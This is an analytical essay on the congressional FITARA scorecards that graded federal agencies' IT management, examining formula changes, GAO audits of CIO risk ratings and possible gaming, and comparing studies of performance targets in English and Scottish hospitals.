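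MeriTalk, a trade publication on federal technology, reported that by September 2024 Harris estimated the savings at $31.4 billion and called the scorecard a highly effective way to drive agencies' behaviour. Some agencies agreed. Jonathan Feibus, chief information security officer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the scorecard helped his agency assess how well its IT management served its mission, according to Government Executive's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform*.

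GAO's case that the grades did some good is a list of numbers that rose while the committee was grading, and those numbers might have risen anyway for several reasons. The grades plausibly did help, since an agency head who expects a hearing twice a year has a reason to ask the CIO about data centres.

### Nobody to compare the agencies with

The committee graded all 24 agencies from the start, so there is no similar group of ungraded agencies to compare them with. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the grades from that of other pressures. Agencies had been closing data centres since 2010, five years before the first grade, and had been reporting savings from portfolio reviews since 2012. FITARA itself imposed new duties in 2014. Agencies would presumably have closed some of the same data centres without the grades.

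The press has blurred the difference between the law and the grades. MeriTalk attributed the $31.4 billion to carrying out FITARA, while Government Executive's summary attributed it to the twice-yearly review. If the $31.4 billion continues the total in Harris's 2022 testimony, then $3.4 billion of it predates the first scorecard.

The savings are weak evidence for other reasons too. They include "avoidances", costs that an agency says it would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe. They are also a running total, which tends to grow regardless of how agencies are doing now. And about a fifth of the increase that Harris described to Congress came from HHS's jump in the six months to May 2018, which may have been mostly late reporting or looser counting.

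### Grades by rank

Grading on a curve shows which agencies are ahead of the others, but not whether they are all improving. Under the 2018 curve (five each of A, B, C and D, and four Fs), the average grade for risk or savings would be 2.1, just over a C, whether every agency doubled its savings or lost all of them.

By July 2022 the committee had changed the curve to eight As, six Bs, six Cs, three Ds and one F, which raised the average to 2.7. Those two components therefore added to agencies' overall grades without any agency having to do anything. The underlying percentages are more useful than the letters, and to GAO's credit, Harris quoted them.

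The share of IT dollars that CIOs flagged as needing attention rose from 24% to 61%, most likely because the committee was giving As for flagging more. Since GAO had found CIOs understating risk, the increase was probably a step toward accuracy. The increase doesn't mean that projects were failing less often or that anybody acted on the flags, and GAO was still finding understated risk in its 2026 audit.

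### Retired components

Once agencies pass a component, the committee tends to retire it. SC Magazine reported that Rep. Jody Hice, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether to drop the data centre component after every agency had received top marks for it. The question was sensible because a component that every agency passes no longer helps anyone decide which agencies to examine.

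Retiring a component on which every agency has an A lowers overall grades. In July 2022 the committee stopped counting data centres and also lost some of its cybersecurity data. One agency's grade rose and eight fell, whereas under the previous method four would have risen and none would have fallen. New components usually start with poor grades and then improve, as cloud computing did in 2024, so part of any rise comes from agencies adapting to the newest components. Grades from different years, such as a C in 2015 and a C in 2021, are therefore not directly comparable.

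A more worrying problem is that agencies may slide back once an issue gets less oversight. At the February 2024 event, Harris cited a recent GAO report on software licences as an example. If she is right, the grade was affecting what agencies did, which supports her case. But it also suggests that they had been working for the grade and that keeping inventories had not become a habit. The committee responded with a "progress tracker", which lets readers follow components that no longer count towards the grade.

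### Points for answering a letter

The July 2022 scorecard previewed a new data centre component, which did not count toward overall grades. Grades for it were to depend on whether agencies planned to close any data centres after October 2022 and whether they had replied to a letter the committee sent on July 13.

| | Replied to the letter | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| No closures planned after October 2022 | A | C |
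| Closures still planned | C | F |

Under this formula, a reply counted as much as finishing the closures. One of the seven agencies with centres still to close could have got a C by replying, the same grade as an agency that had finished its closures but not replied.

The same thing had already happened in a component that did count. The Commerce, Defense and Justice departments got an F for working capital funds in May 2018 because they hadn't answered the committee's questions. By December 2018 they had answered, and Commerce and Defense got a C and Justice a D. Commerce and Defense got their Cs for having a general departmental fund, which they may well have had all along.

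Marking agencies that withhold information as "no response" would be clearer than giving them an F, because readers will assume that an F for IT modernisation reflects the agency's modernisation work. But the committee can't grade what agencies won't tell it, and penalising silence is an easy way to get information.

### The gains that somebody else checked

The licence inventories seem to me the strongest evidence on Harris's list, because GAO decided whether each agency had met the standard and we know roughly what happened beforehand.

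GAO recommended better management of software licences in 2014, and a July 2016 law required agencies to keep inventories of them. Only three agencies had an inventory in June 2017, when the House Oversight Committee first graded licence management. The number rose to seven in November 2017, ten in May 2018 and 18 in December 2018. The committee attributed much of the rise in overall grades that December to this component.

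Agencies had completed three inventories after three years of recommendations and almost a year of legal obligation, and they completed 15 more during 18 months of grading. This fits the idea that publicity gets managers' attention. But inventories take time to build, and some agencies may have started when the law passed and finished after the grading began. GAO's other condition, that agencies use the inventory to make buying decisions, is closer to the purpose than having one.

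Cybersecurity offers a second test, because inspectors general rate agencies' security programmes from 1 to 5 regardless of what the committee does. Across the 23 agencies with public ratings, the average rose from 2.7 in the May 2018 scorecard to 3.1 in the July 2022 scorecard. Sixteen agencies improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The gain was modest, and by July 2022 only three agencies had reached a 4, the level that counts as effective. Over the same period, the number of agencies with an overall C or better rose from 15 to 22. Again, there are no ungraded agencies for comparison, and the questions inspectors general answer can change from year to year.

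The cloud component, which replaced the data centre component in February 2024, was initially based on GAO's own preliminary findings on whether agencies followed OMB's cloud guidance. One agency got an A on it at first, and eight did in September 2024. Harris said the record grades that month were mostly due to this component and another on how CIOs evaluate investments. Agencies reported their own savings, six-month delivery plans and risk ratings.

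The scorecard also leaves out OMB, which has its own duties under FITARA. On the day the record grades came out, GAO reported that OMB was not meeting any of the law's three requirements on high-risk investments. Over three years, 17 investments at eight agencies should have had a special review. Nine got some kind of review, but none of those reviews fully met the law. Agencies planned to spend almost $300 million on the 17 investments that year. The reviews are supposed to catch failing projects early, which was much of the reason for collecting risk ratings. The missing reviews did not lower any agency's grade.

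### The end of the hearings

For its first seven years, the scorecard had support from both parties and usually came with a hearing where agency officials had to explain their grades. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and did not continue the scorecard. Rep. Gerry Connolly, the Virginia Democrat who co-wrote FITARA, issued the next three editions himself, with GAO's help, and presented them at roundtables.

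Connolly said that Rep. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, had abandoned the scorecard after promising hearings. A Republican spokesperson replied that the subcommittee had held a dozen hearings in the past year on IT management, AI and cybersecurity. Both could be true, because a hearing on AI can be good oversight without comparing 24 agencies. A minority-party roundtable also has less force than a hearing, since the minority can't compel anyone to attend.

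The September 2024 scorecard was the eighteenth and appears to be the last so far. MeriTalk reported in December 2025, after Connolly's death, that none had followed it, and calls in 2026 to revive the scorecard suggest that none has come out since. The best grades on record come from a period when the political stakes had fallen, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to pressure from hearings. Agencies may have responded to publicity alone, or the components may have become easier to satisfy.

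### The closure of the IT Dashboard

In April 2026 the scorecard also lost its main source of data, the IT Dashboard. In *Open Letter to the American Taxpayer*, federal CIO Barbaccia announced that OMB would wind down the dashboard, which he called costly and inefficient. Agencies would then report only what the law requires, and OMB would keep publishing that.

There was a reasonable case for closing the site. The General Services Administration had spent about $25.4 million on it since 2021, according to Federal News Network. Former officials said that updating it had become a compliance exercise that CIOs did at most twice a year, and that lawmakers had lost interest in it. Implausibly many projects had green or yellow ratings, given how federal IT projects usually go. Kristine Lam, the former OMB and House committee official, asked what the point of the data was if decision-makers did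 not use it. Tony Scott, federal CIO under Obama, suggested measuring customers' experience and the cost of each transaction instead.

But the site let outsiders see the same figures as OMB and recalculate a grade. Agencies sent some of what replaced it to OMB by email. In *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), a March memo, OMB told CIOs to send a report by the tenth of each month, with the sixth and last due in October 2026 unless OMB decided to continue. FITARA still requires CIOs to rate the risk of major investments and OMB to publish details of them, so the risk component could survive. Bracken reported in October that GAO wants agencies to make the ratings accurate and timely before they move to a new system.

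### Whether a revived scorecard would grade AI

The main advocate of a revival is Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat and Connolly's former chief of staff. In June 2026 he discussed plans to restore oversight of federal IT and push for AI policy, according to *Lawmaker warns of administration's 'fetishization' of Silicon Valley startups* (Kelley, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026). In November, after Democrats had won the House, Wakeman reported that Walkinshaw had called for a revival as part of rebuilding government after DOGE's cuts.

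A new scorecard would probably cover AI. In December 2025 Walkinshaw said that he and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, another Virginia Democrat, had discussed keeping the parts of the old scorecard that were still relevant and adding stronger categories for AI and cybersecurity. Ideally, he also wanted Congress to legally require agencies to compile the data. That requirement would have protected the scorecard from the closure of the Dashboard, but a majority that didn't want to publish grades could still have declined to.

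Neither he nor Connolly settled what an AI grade would measure. In 2024 Connolly thought Congress should start with how agencies recruit, train and keep people who understand AI, while Harris wanted the scorecard to cover agencies' adoption of the technology. Both would be easy to count, but neither would show whether an agency had tested its systems. Subramanyam said it was "not easy" to be sure that a grade reflected what people wanted from federal IT.

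## What audits and changes of formula show about the FITARA numbers

The old FITARA scorecards allow a partial test of Subramanyam's worry, because the committee changed some of its formulas while grading the same 24 agencies. An agency can't do much to its systems in the six or seven months between editions, so if its figure jumps in the edition that introduces a new formula, the formula is the most likely reason. GAO also audited the CIOs' software certifications in 2017 and their risk ratings in 2016 and 2026.

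### Software projects under two formulas

For the first nine editions, the software component relied on agencies to certify which of their own projects delivered working functions in small steps. OMB then dropped the question from the yearly IT budget submission, so from July 2020 to December 2021 GAO worked out the figure from projects' start and completion dates. The question came back in the submission for fiscal year 2023, and in July 2022 the House Oversight Committee returned to self-certification. The percentages below come from the committee's July 2022 scorecard, and the project counts from its May 2018 scorecard.

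| Agency | Dec 2019 (self-certified) | July 2020 (dates) | Dec 2021 (dates) | July 2022 (self-certified) | Projects in May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76% | 59% | 16% | 100% | 3 |
| Social Security | 73% | 75% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| Treasury | 81% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 72 |
| Energy | 19% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13 |
| Labor | 92% | 50% | 96% | 100% | 26 |
| Average of all 24 agencies | 81% | 80% | 79% | 87% | 32 |

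When GAO first switched from self-certification to dates in 2020, the average hardly moved. Thirteen agencies fell and nine rose, with Energy going from 19% to 100%. If agencies had been inflating their certifications across the board, the average should have dropped. When self-certification came back, however, twelve agencies certified all their projects, though only two had reached 100% on dates seven months earlier. That looks like exaggeration, since certifying is easy.

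The figures were also erratic while the formula stayed the same. An agency's figure moved by an average of 17 points at each of the two formula changes, and by an average of 3 to 15 points between the other editions from November 2017 to July 2022. The 15-point average was in June 2019, when Energy fell from 100% to 24% and Defense rose from 33% to 91%.

NASA's 16% and Social Security's 0% followed sudden drops. In December 2020 NASA had scored 59% on dates and Social Security 75%. By July 2021, under the same formula, they had 17% and 0%. Perhaps both had entered their projects differently for a new budget year. A formula based on dates would presumably fail a two-year project even if the team released something every month, so these low scores may have been as misleading as the 100% that followed. NASA had three projects in May 2018, each worth 33 points. It must have had more by 2021,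 since three projects can't produce 16%, but the committee had stopped printing the counts by July 2022.

Treasury went from 75% to 0% and got an F. The zero is hard to believe, because Treasury had reported 59 of its 72 projects as incremental in May 2018, four years earlier, and an agency gaming the scorecard would not aim for an F. Someone at Treasury may have left the new question blank, or someone processing the data may have counted missing answers as "no". The original submission would show which. To check the figures for NASA and Social Security, an auditor would have to sample projects and look up when users actually received working software.

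GAO's 2017 audit found that CIOs had certified 62% of major software investments as adequately using incremental development in fiscal year 2017, a lower figure than the scorecard's. The House Oversight Committee quoted that result in May 2018 on the same page as a table in which 667 of 756 projects, or 88%, planned to deliver every six months. The two figures measure different things, since one investment can contain several projects. A CIO can also reasonably decide that a project planning to deliver every six months is still not using incremental development adequately. GAO made 19 recommendations to improve the accuracy of the reports or the policies behind them, and agencies had carried out 17 by July 2022.

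Harris's evidence of improvement in this component compares figures from before and after the formula changed. The 58% for November 2015 was self-certified, while the 81% for December 2021 was calculated from dates. Compared with the self-certified 88% of May 2018, 81% would look like a decline. In July 2022 Harris told the committee that about 82% of federal IT projects followed the scorecard's best practices, according to FedScoop's *FITARA has helped agencies save $24.8B on federal IT projects*. So the government-wide figure had barely changed since December 2021, while NASA, Social Security and Treasury had each moved by at least 75 points.

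### Cybersecurity grades without OMB's figures

OMB supplied the figures on White House security targets that made up half of each cybersecurity grade. The committee credited the figures to OMB but did not explain who had measured them. OMB stopped reporting them in 2021, so the July 2022 cybersecurity grades used only the inspectors general's ratings.

| Cybersecurity grade | December 2021 | July 2022 |
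|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 9 |
| F | 0 | 10 |

Scores fell at 18 of the 23 agencies and rose at none. A real decline in performance can't explain much of the drop, because the inspectors general's average rating was higher than in 2018. Gaming can't explain it either, since the agencies had done nothing new.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers Float FITARA Changes as Scores Get Dragged Down by Missing Data* reports that Connolly blamed the lower scores on missing OMB data and said OMB had "acknowledged mistakes". Harris said the cybersecurity grade did not accurately reflect where agencies stood, because it rested on one measure. She thought the other categories were accurate, though they included the software component, on which Treasury had just scored 0%.

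Even if she is right about the new grades, the old ones may have been wrong too. Seven of the ten agencies that failed in July 2022 had a C the previous December. When the committee first described the formula, it gave the example of an agency whose B from its inspector general and D on the targets combined into a C. By the same arithmetic, an agency with an F from its inspector general needed an A on the targets to get a C. Inspectors general may have rated some of the seven a little higher the year before, but most of these agencies must have been scoring well on the targets.

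They had not always done so. The Commerce Department, one of the seven, met two of its ten targets in May 2018. Its grade reached a C at some point between then and July 2022, yet its inspector general rated it 2.6 out of 5 in 2018 and 2.4 in the July 2022 scorecard. Campbell's law predicts this kind of gap between a number agencies work towards and an outside judgement of the same work. But agencies could also have installed the protections that the targets covered while the rest of their security programmes stayed weak. An inspector general could check whether they did by measuring a few of the targets again at agencies like Commerce.

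The committee's method of converting ratings to grades also contributed to the ten Fs. It divided each rating by five and graded the result on a school scale, so an agency rated 3 got 60% and a D, while one whose programme just reached the effective level, a 4, got 80% and a B.

The loss of the OMB data does not account for every drop in overall grades. The Defense Department had no public cybersecurity rating, but its overall grade still fell from a C+ to a D+, according to MeriTalk (2022). The more likely cause is that the committee removed the data centre component. Defense's CIO, John Sherman, told the hearing that the department was better than its grade.

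### HHS's savings after the jump

HHS's reported savings jumped to $4.3 billion in May 2018, which moved the department from 22nd to first among the 24 agencies on this component. The committee published no explanation from the department.

Over the next four years HHS's total rose by only about $1.3 billion. If HHS had really saved over $4 billion in six months, it would probably have gone on to save more than the roughly $300 million a year this represents. The slow growth is more consistent with HHS reporting several years of savings at once than with a permanently broader definition of savings, which should have raised the later figures too. The November 2017 figure may also have been the abnormal one, since HHS then reported savings worth 0.4% of its three-year IT budget, while the typical agency reported about 3%.

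Other agencies made similar jumps. Between June and December 2019, the savings of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, rose from 1.1% of its IT budget to 32.3%. They later reached 41.5%, then fell to 11.5% in July 2022. Because the savings are a running total, either the agency's reported IT budget more than tripled or it withdrew some of the savings.

The $24.8 billion in savings that Harris cited to the committee in July 2022 is the sum of the agencies' own figures in that month's scorecard, including $5.6 billion from HHS. OMB no longer does the yearly portfolio reviews the law requires, citing a lack of resources, according to a MeriTalk report on a GAO study. Agencies posted a savings file on their websites every quarter. Archived copies of HHS's files from November 2017 and May 2018 could settle the matter if they give the year of each saving.

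### Risk ratings before the grades began

GAO has checked the CIOs' risk ratings more closely than any other FITARA number. For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), auditors made their own assessments of 95 investments that were spending at least 80% of their budgets on development. They compared these with the CIOs' ratings from April 2015, the month the audit began, so that the audit would not influence the ratings. The first scorecard came out seven months later, so the audit provides a baseline for the whole period of grading.

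For each investment the auditors started from the agency's own risk register, a list of things that could go wrong with scores for how likely and how damaging each would be. They added figures on cost and schedule, briefings and earlier audits. The Dashboard shows high and moderately high risk as red, medium as yellow, and anything lower as green. GAO found more risk than the CIO in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13. Its lists of individual investments give this fuller comparison:

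| | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIO: green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| CIO: yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| CIO: red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

CIOs rated 34 of the 95 investments yellow or red, while GAO rated 80 that way. The CIOs' ratings also gave almost no indication of which investments GAO considered worst. GAO gave a red to 38% of the investments that CIOs had rated green, 41% of the yellows and 33% of the reds. Rewarding agencies for reporting more risk can correct ratings that understate risk across the board. It does much less if the ratings don't distinguish troubled projects from the others, because an agency could flag nearly everything and Congress would still not know which projects to examine.

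Some of the mismatch had an innocent cause, because CIOs had not updated 40 of the ratings that month. GAO matched only 5 of those, but it also disagreed with most of the updated ratings, matching 17 of 55. Defense, which updated its ratings twice a year, accounted for 25 of the 40. If GAO had used Defense's next update, in June, its matches with Defense's ratings would have risen from 4 to 10.

When rating projects, six agencies, including the departments of Education, State and Veterans Affairs (VA), checked whether each project had a risk plan and an up-to-date risk register but did not consider the risks listed in it. GAO's own ratings matched two of their 14. HHS left risk out of its ratings, and GAO's matched one of its nine. HHS had rated one project red partly because the team hadn't submitted required data.

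GAO's own scoring method has weaknesses. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said project teams sometimes inflate the scores in a risk register to get management's attention, which would make GAO's assessment of risk too high. Defense told GAO that all its projects were inherently risky and that it rated them relative to one another. CIOs may also have information that never gets into a register. In an earlier review, published in December 2013, GAO judged 53 of 80 ratings consistent with the risk, compared with 22 of 95 when it used its own scoring. Ratings may have become less accurate in between, but the two audits used different tests, so much of the difference may come from GAO's method.

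That 2013 review also found that Energy had reclassified several supercomputers as facilities and that Commerce had reclassified its satellite ground systems. These changes took both sets of projects off the Dashboard, although GAO considered them clearly IT. FITARA grades did not exist yet, so the scorecard can't have caused this.

### Rewarding agencies for reporting risk

Under the committee's curve for risk, a small change in a rating could earn a lot of credit. Moving an investment one step on the five-point scale, from moderately low risk to medium, changes it from green to yellow, and its whole budget then counts as at risk.

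| Share of major IT spending rated yellow or red | Nov 2015 | Nov 2017 | May 2018 | Dec 2018 | Dec 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 11% | 43% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 95% |
| National Science Foundation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Energy | 4% | 14% | 84% | 93% | 10% | 57% |
| Education | 2% | 18% | 75% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| VA | 19% | 41% | 24% | 100% | 63% | 85% |

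The first four agencies in the table each rose by at least 50 points between November 2017 and May 2018, and all except Education got an A. It is unlikely that their projects all went wrong in the same six months. Either the agencies had started to report risks they already had, or they had learned what the grade rewarded, or both.

HHS has a good case that its reporting improved. It told GAO that it had adopted a new rating method in January 2016 that accounted for risk. GAO had rated all nine HHS investments in its sample yellow or red, while HHS had rated three of them green, including the federal health insurance marketplace behind HealthCare.gov. So 93% may be closer to the truth than 11%, although GAO sampled only projects in heavy development, which are usually riskier than systems already in use.

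The timing of the method changes fits the jumps less well. HHS's figure was still 14% in June 2017, almost a year and a half after it said the new method had begun. The follow-up notes to GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) date the changes at other agencies, and these don't match the jumps either. Energy changed its method in December 2016, but its figure jumped about a year later. Education's jump came more than a year before its new guidance of September 2019. Interior and Homeland Security changed their methods in spring 2017, and their figures fell over the following months. Treasury comes closest to the expected pattern. It changed its method in July 2016, and its figure rose from 12% to 40% by June 2017.

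We can learn very little from the National Science Foundation's jump, because it involved so little money and GAO did not include the foundation in its 2016 sample. The foundation had rated nothing red from 2009 to early 2012 and reported no spending at risk in any of the first five scorecards, which suggests it had been too optimistic, but rating all its spending at risk is no more informative.

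Agencies also had a reason to prefer yellow to red. If a CIO rates an investment high-risk for four quarters in a row, the law requires a special review. If the investment is still high-risk a year later, OMB must refuse new development money until the CIO has dealt with the causes. A yellow rating earned the same credit on the scorecard and carried neither consequence.

By July 2022 an agency had to rate 86% of its spending yellow or red to get an A. VA, at 85%, got a B. NASA reported no spending at risk and got the only F. NASA may have been hiding trouble, but an agency whose projects were all in good shape would also have gotten an F.

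To tell candour from gaming, an analyst would need to compare each investment's rating history with its risk register for the same months. Risk ratings should have risen most for projects with serious registered risks if an agency had become more candid, but for nearly all projects, and probably only to yellow, if it was working for the grade. A mostly yellow portfolio would not by itself prove gaming, since GAO rated seven of HHS's nine investments yellow.

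### The same check ten years later

In October 2026, GAO published a second audit under the same main title, *IT Dashboard*, using CIO ratings from April 2025. Together, the two audits are the closest thing to an independent before-and-after test of the ratings.

| | Ratings from April 2015 | Ratings from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments reviewed | 95 at 15 agencies | 53 at 12 agencies |
| GAO found more risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
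| GAO agreed | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| GAO found less risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
| Ratings not updated in time | 40, against a monthly test | 21, against agencies' own schedules |

The ratings seem to have become more accurate, since GAO agreed with about half of them, up from less than a quarter. But the samples differ, because the second included only investments with at least $35 million in planned development spending, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026), a blog post on the full audit, and larger projects may get more careful ratings.

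The scorecard may have helped, but GAO had also pressed the agencies directly, making 25 recommendations about the ratings to 15 agencies in 2016. Agencies had fully carried out only 14 of them by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*. HHS did not send in its new guidance until October 2023. Every agency had received grades, recommendations or both, so the audits can't show which one worked.

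GAO marked four of the recommendations as implemented after OMB relaxed the rule behind them. The recommendations had told Defense, Education, Homeland Security and Social Security to update their ratings as often as OMB required, which was monthly. After the 2016 audit, OMB dropped the monthly requirement. GAO then tested the four agencies against OMB's looser expectation of about two updates a year and found that most of their investments met it, though four at Homeland Security had no update at all in the year GAO examined.

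Late updates remained a problem in 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times, 18 of the 21 late ratings came from HHS, Commerce and Homeland Security, and all nine HHS ratings were late. HHS told GAO that job cuts in April 2025 had affected the responsible team during an update. If projects tend to run into trouble as they go on, an old rating will usually understate the risk, even when no one intends to mislead. This may account for some of the 24 understated ratings, and GAO could test it by comparing the late ratings with the on-time ones, as it did in 2016.

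Bureaucracy Times also points out that an agency updating its ratings twice a year can't show four consecutive quarters of high risk, so the legal review might never begin.

One project, the Transportation Department's satellite-based system for tracking aircraft, appears in both audits. In 2015 the department rated it green and GAO rated it red. Ten years later GAO rated it high risk, and the department rated it medium or lower. The department agreed with GAO's latest recommendations. Commerce and Defense rejected theirs, and Homeland Security accepted one on timeliness but not the one on accuracy, as Bracken reported.

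VA is the most suspicious case. It rated all its major spending at risk from December 2018 to July 2020, when the committee was ranking agencies on reported risk and holding hearings about it. In April 2025, after the hearings had ended, VA was understating the risk of all six investments that GAO reviewed, and rated four of them "low". An agency would behave this way if it reported risk to improve its grade. But six investments are a small part of VA's portfolio, and VA had also replaced its rating formula by September 2021. Quarterly ratings for all its major investments from 2020 to 2025 would show whether reported risk dropped when the formula changed, when the hearings stopped, or only for these six.

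VA accepted GAO's finding and told the auditors that it had since restructured the six investments and spread their risks across other projects. It has promised to trace those risks and reassess the ratings by December 31, 2026.

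## Studies of targets and grades in hospitals, schools, restaurants and job training

FITARA had no comparison group, but researchers studying other public services have sometimes had one, such as a neighbouring country without the target or schools that narrowly avoided an F. Some could also check the reported figures against records that were not used for grading.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

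In 2000 the government limited how long patients in England could wait for a planned hospital admission, such as a hip operation. Nobody was to wait more than 18 months by March 2001, and the limit would shrink each year until it reached six months at the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results, could dismiss the managers of hospitals that failed, and gave successful hospitals more freedom. Scotland, which had taken charge of its own health service in 1999, kept a 12-month guarantee with exceptions. It published no waiting times for individual hospitals and attached no penalties.

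Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets. They measured how much waits changed in each country between the late 1990s and 2000–2004, and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one, a method called difference-in-differences. Relative to Scotland, the share of patients on the English list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the data. On the lower estimates, that was a fall of about 20% from the 1997 level. The share waiting over nine months fell by about 35%, and the share waiting over a year by about 60%.

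The choice of data mattered because the two countries counted differently. Scotland's published figures left out patients who had turned down a date, were temporarily unavailable or had a low clinical priority. In December 2002 they covered about 79,000 of the roughly 109,000 people waiting. They showed almost no one waiting over a year, but Scotland would have missed its guarantee if it had counted patients the English way. Scotland had the more flattering statistics even though it had no dismissals or published league tables, which suggests that pressure is not the only thing that distorts figures.

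In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues also looked at how long patients had waited by the time they were admitted. They took the waiting times from hospital treatment records, which neither government used to judge hospitals.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the English targets, relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile (nine in ten patients waited less) | 55 days shorter |
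| Wait at the 10th percentile | 1 day longer |
| Planned admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack | 2.1 percentage points lower, against an average of 15.8% |

Hospitals therefore seem to have treated more people without neglecting emergencies. But the 13-day difference is less impressive than it first sounds, because most of it came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The same regression implies that the average English wait fell by only four or five days, while the average Scottish wait rose by about eight. The estimate is valid only if English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. That is plausible, since waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland.

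The team also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured pressure on a hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the time limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. When that share was one percentage point higher, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter. It also stopped counting the waiting time of about 22 more, removing 14 from the list and suspending 8.

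Some of those patients will have died, had treatment elsewhere or really been unavailable. Propper and colleagues suggest that hospitals were managing their lists better, or that the removals were too few to affect health. They found no rise in deaths among patients in hospital, but acknowledge that patients who never got treated would not appear in their measures.

Hospitals could also make patients wait before the official count began. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English waits between 2006 and 2009. Official waiting times fell drastically in those years, but total waiting time did not decline. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the official list. Marques and colleagues studied later years than Propper's team, so both may be right, but the official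 wait had evidently become a poor guide to total waiting time.

Waits didn't pile up just under the limit, as predicted by those who expected gaming, probably because the limit fell every year. A patient left waiting for 14 months under a 15-month limit would break the 12-month limit soon afterwards. The government had also announced the whole schedule in advance, so hospitals had no reason to hold back improvements for fear of a tougher target the next year (the ratchet effect).

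Neither paper can separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the dismissals, publicity and extra money that arrived at the same time. When Propper and colleagues adjusted for health spending per person in each country, all their estimates remained statistically significant. Adjusting for staff numbers instead made the estimates smaller but did not change their direction.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

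From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, transfer or admit 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. *Emergency department crowding*, a systematic review, summarises a study by Mason of 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals over four years, in which the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, and found large improvements between 2003 and 2006. They looked for effort substitution and gaming, and found no evidence of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

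The target applied to the whole of England, so there was no untouched group. Some researchers also doubted that hospitals could have reached 98% by working faster. Mayhew and Smith (2006), in *Using Queuing Theory to Analyse Completion Times in Accident and Emergency Departments*, modelled a department as a queue. In its simplest version, a patient goes through one stage of treatment and the time in the department follows an exponential distribution. If P is the share of patients who finish within z hours, the average time is:

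average time = −z / ln(1 − P)

In 2003, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the emergency department, which gives an average stay of about 2.7 hours under the researchers' formula. For 98% of patients to finish within four hours, the average would have to fall to about one hour. The researchers' main model sends 60% of patients through one stage and 40% through two. They concluded that some of the improvement came from better management, but that hospitals could not have met the target without relabelling patients. One way was to move them to a "medical assessment unit", where the four-hour clock stopped.

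The model does not account for staff watching the clock. Nurses hurried patients who were approaching four hours, which let a department meet the target without cutting its average to an hour. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike of departures right at four hours in records from 2011 to 2013. Screens in many departments changed colour as a patient neared the limit. By then the target was 95%, and a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient.

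Gruber's team had no data from before the target, so they estimated what waiting times would have been without it by fitting a smooth curve to the times well away from four hours. They then compared this curve with the actual waiting times around the limit. Patients affected by the target spent 21 minutes less in the department, and those it moved from above four hours to below spent 59 minutes less on average. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra patients used hardly any hospital resources once admitted, so their admissions look like a way to stop the four-hour clock. These admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

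Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. The reduction varied with how ill patients were, as did the time saved. It hardly varied with how full the wards were, although that affected admissions. The team concluded that saving time had reduced deaths and the extra admissions had not.

This result depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like those they didn't. The team compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference, but staff may have noticed things that no one wrote down. The estimates changed little between versions. Gruber and colleagues put the time saved at 19 minutes in their 2018 draft and 21 minutes in the version published in 2023, and the 14% figure is the same in both.

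Kelman and Friedman found no gaming, but they studied the first years of the target. Gruber's team found many pointless admissions in records of individual visits from years when hospitals paid fines.

The spike also varied between hospitals with similar official results. *Performing or not performing* (Eatock, Cooke and Young, 2017) compared two hospitals that had similar patients and missed the limit for 4.7% and 4.5% of them in 2014–15. At one, 20.8% of patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, compared with 8.6% at the other. An inspector who saw only the official figure would have rated them about the same. But the authors chose the pair to illustrate the point, and their data can't explain the difference.

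Some of the spike probably comes from how staff recorded times. The healthcare data company CHKS (2016) found a spike at 240 minutes across English hospitals and a matching one among the few patients recorded as having died in the department. Deaths would not naturally cluster at 240 minutes, so staff were most likely adjusting or rounding the times. Eatock and colleagues say that times were rounded down, and that staff sometimes filled in records later, after a rush, so the inaccuracies may not have been deliberate.

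Staff also gamed New Zealand's six-hour limit. In at least four health districts, they discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or stopped the clock on patients who had not left.

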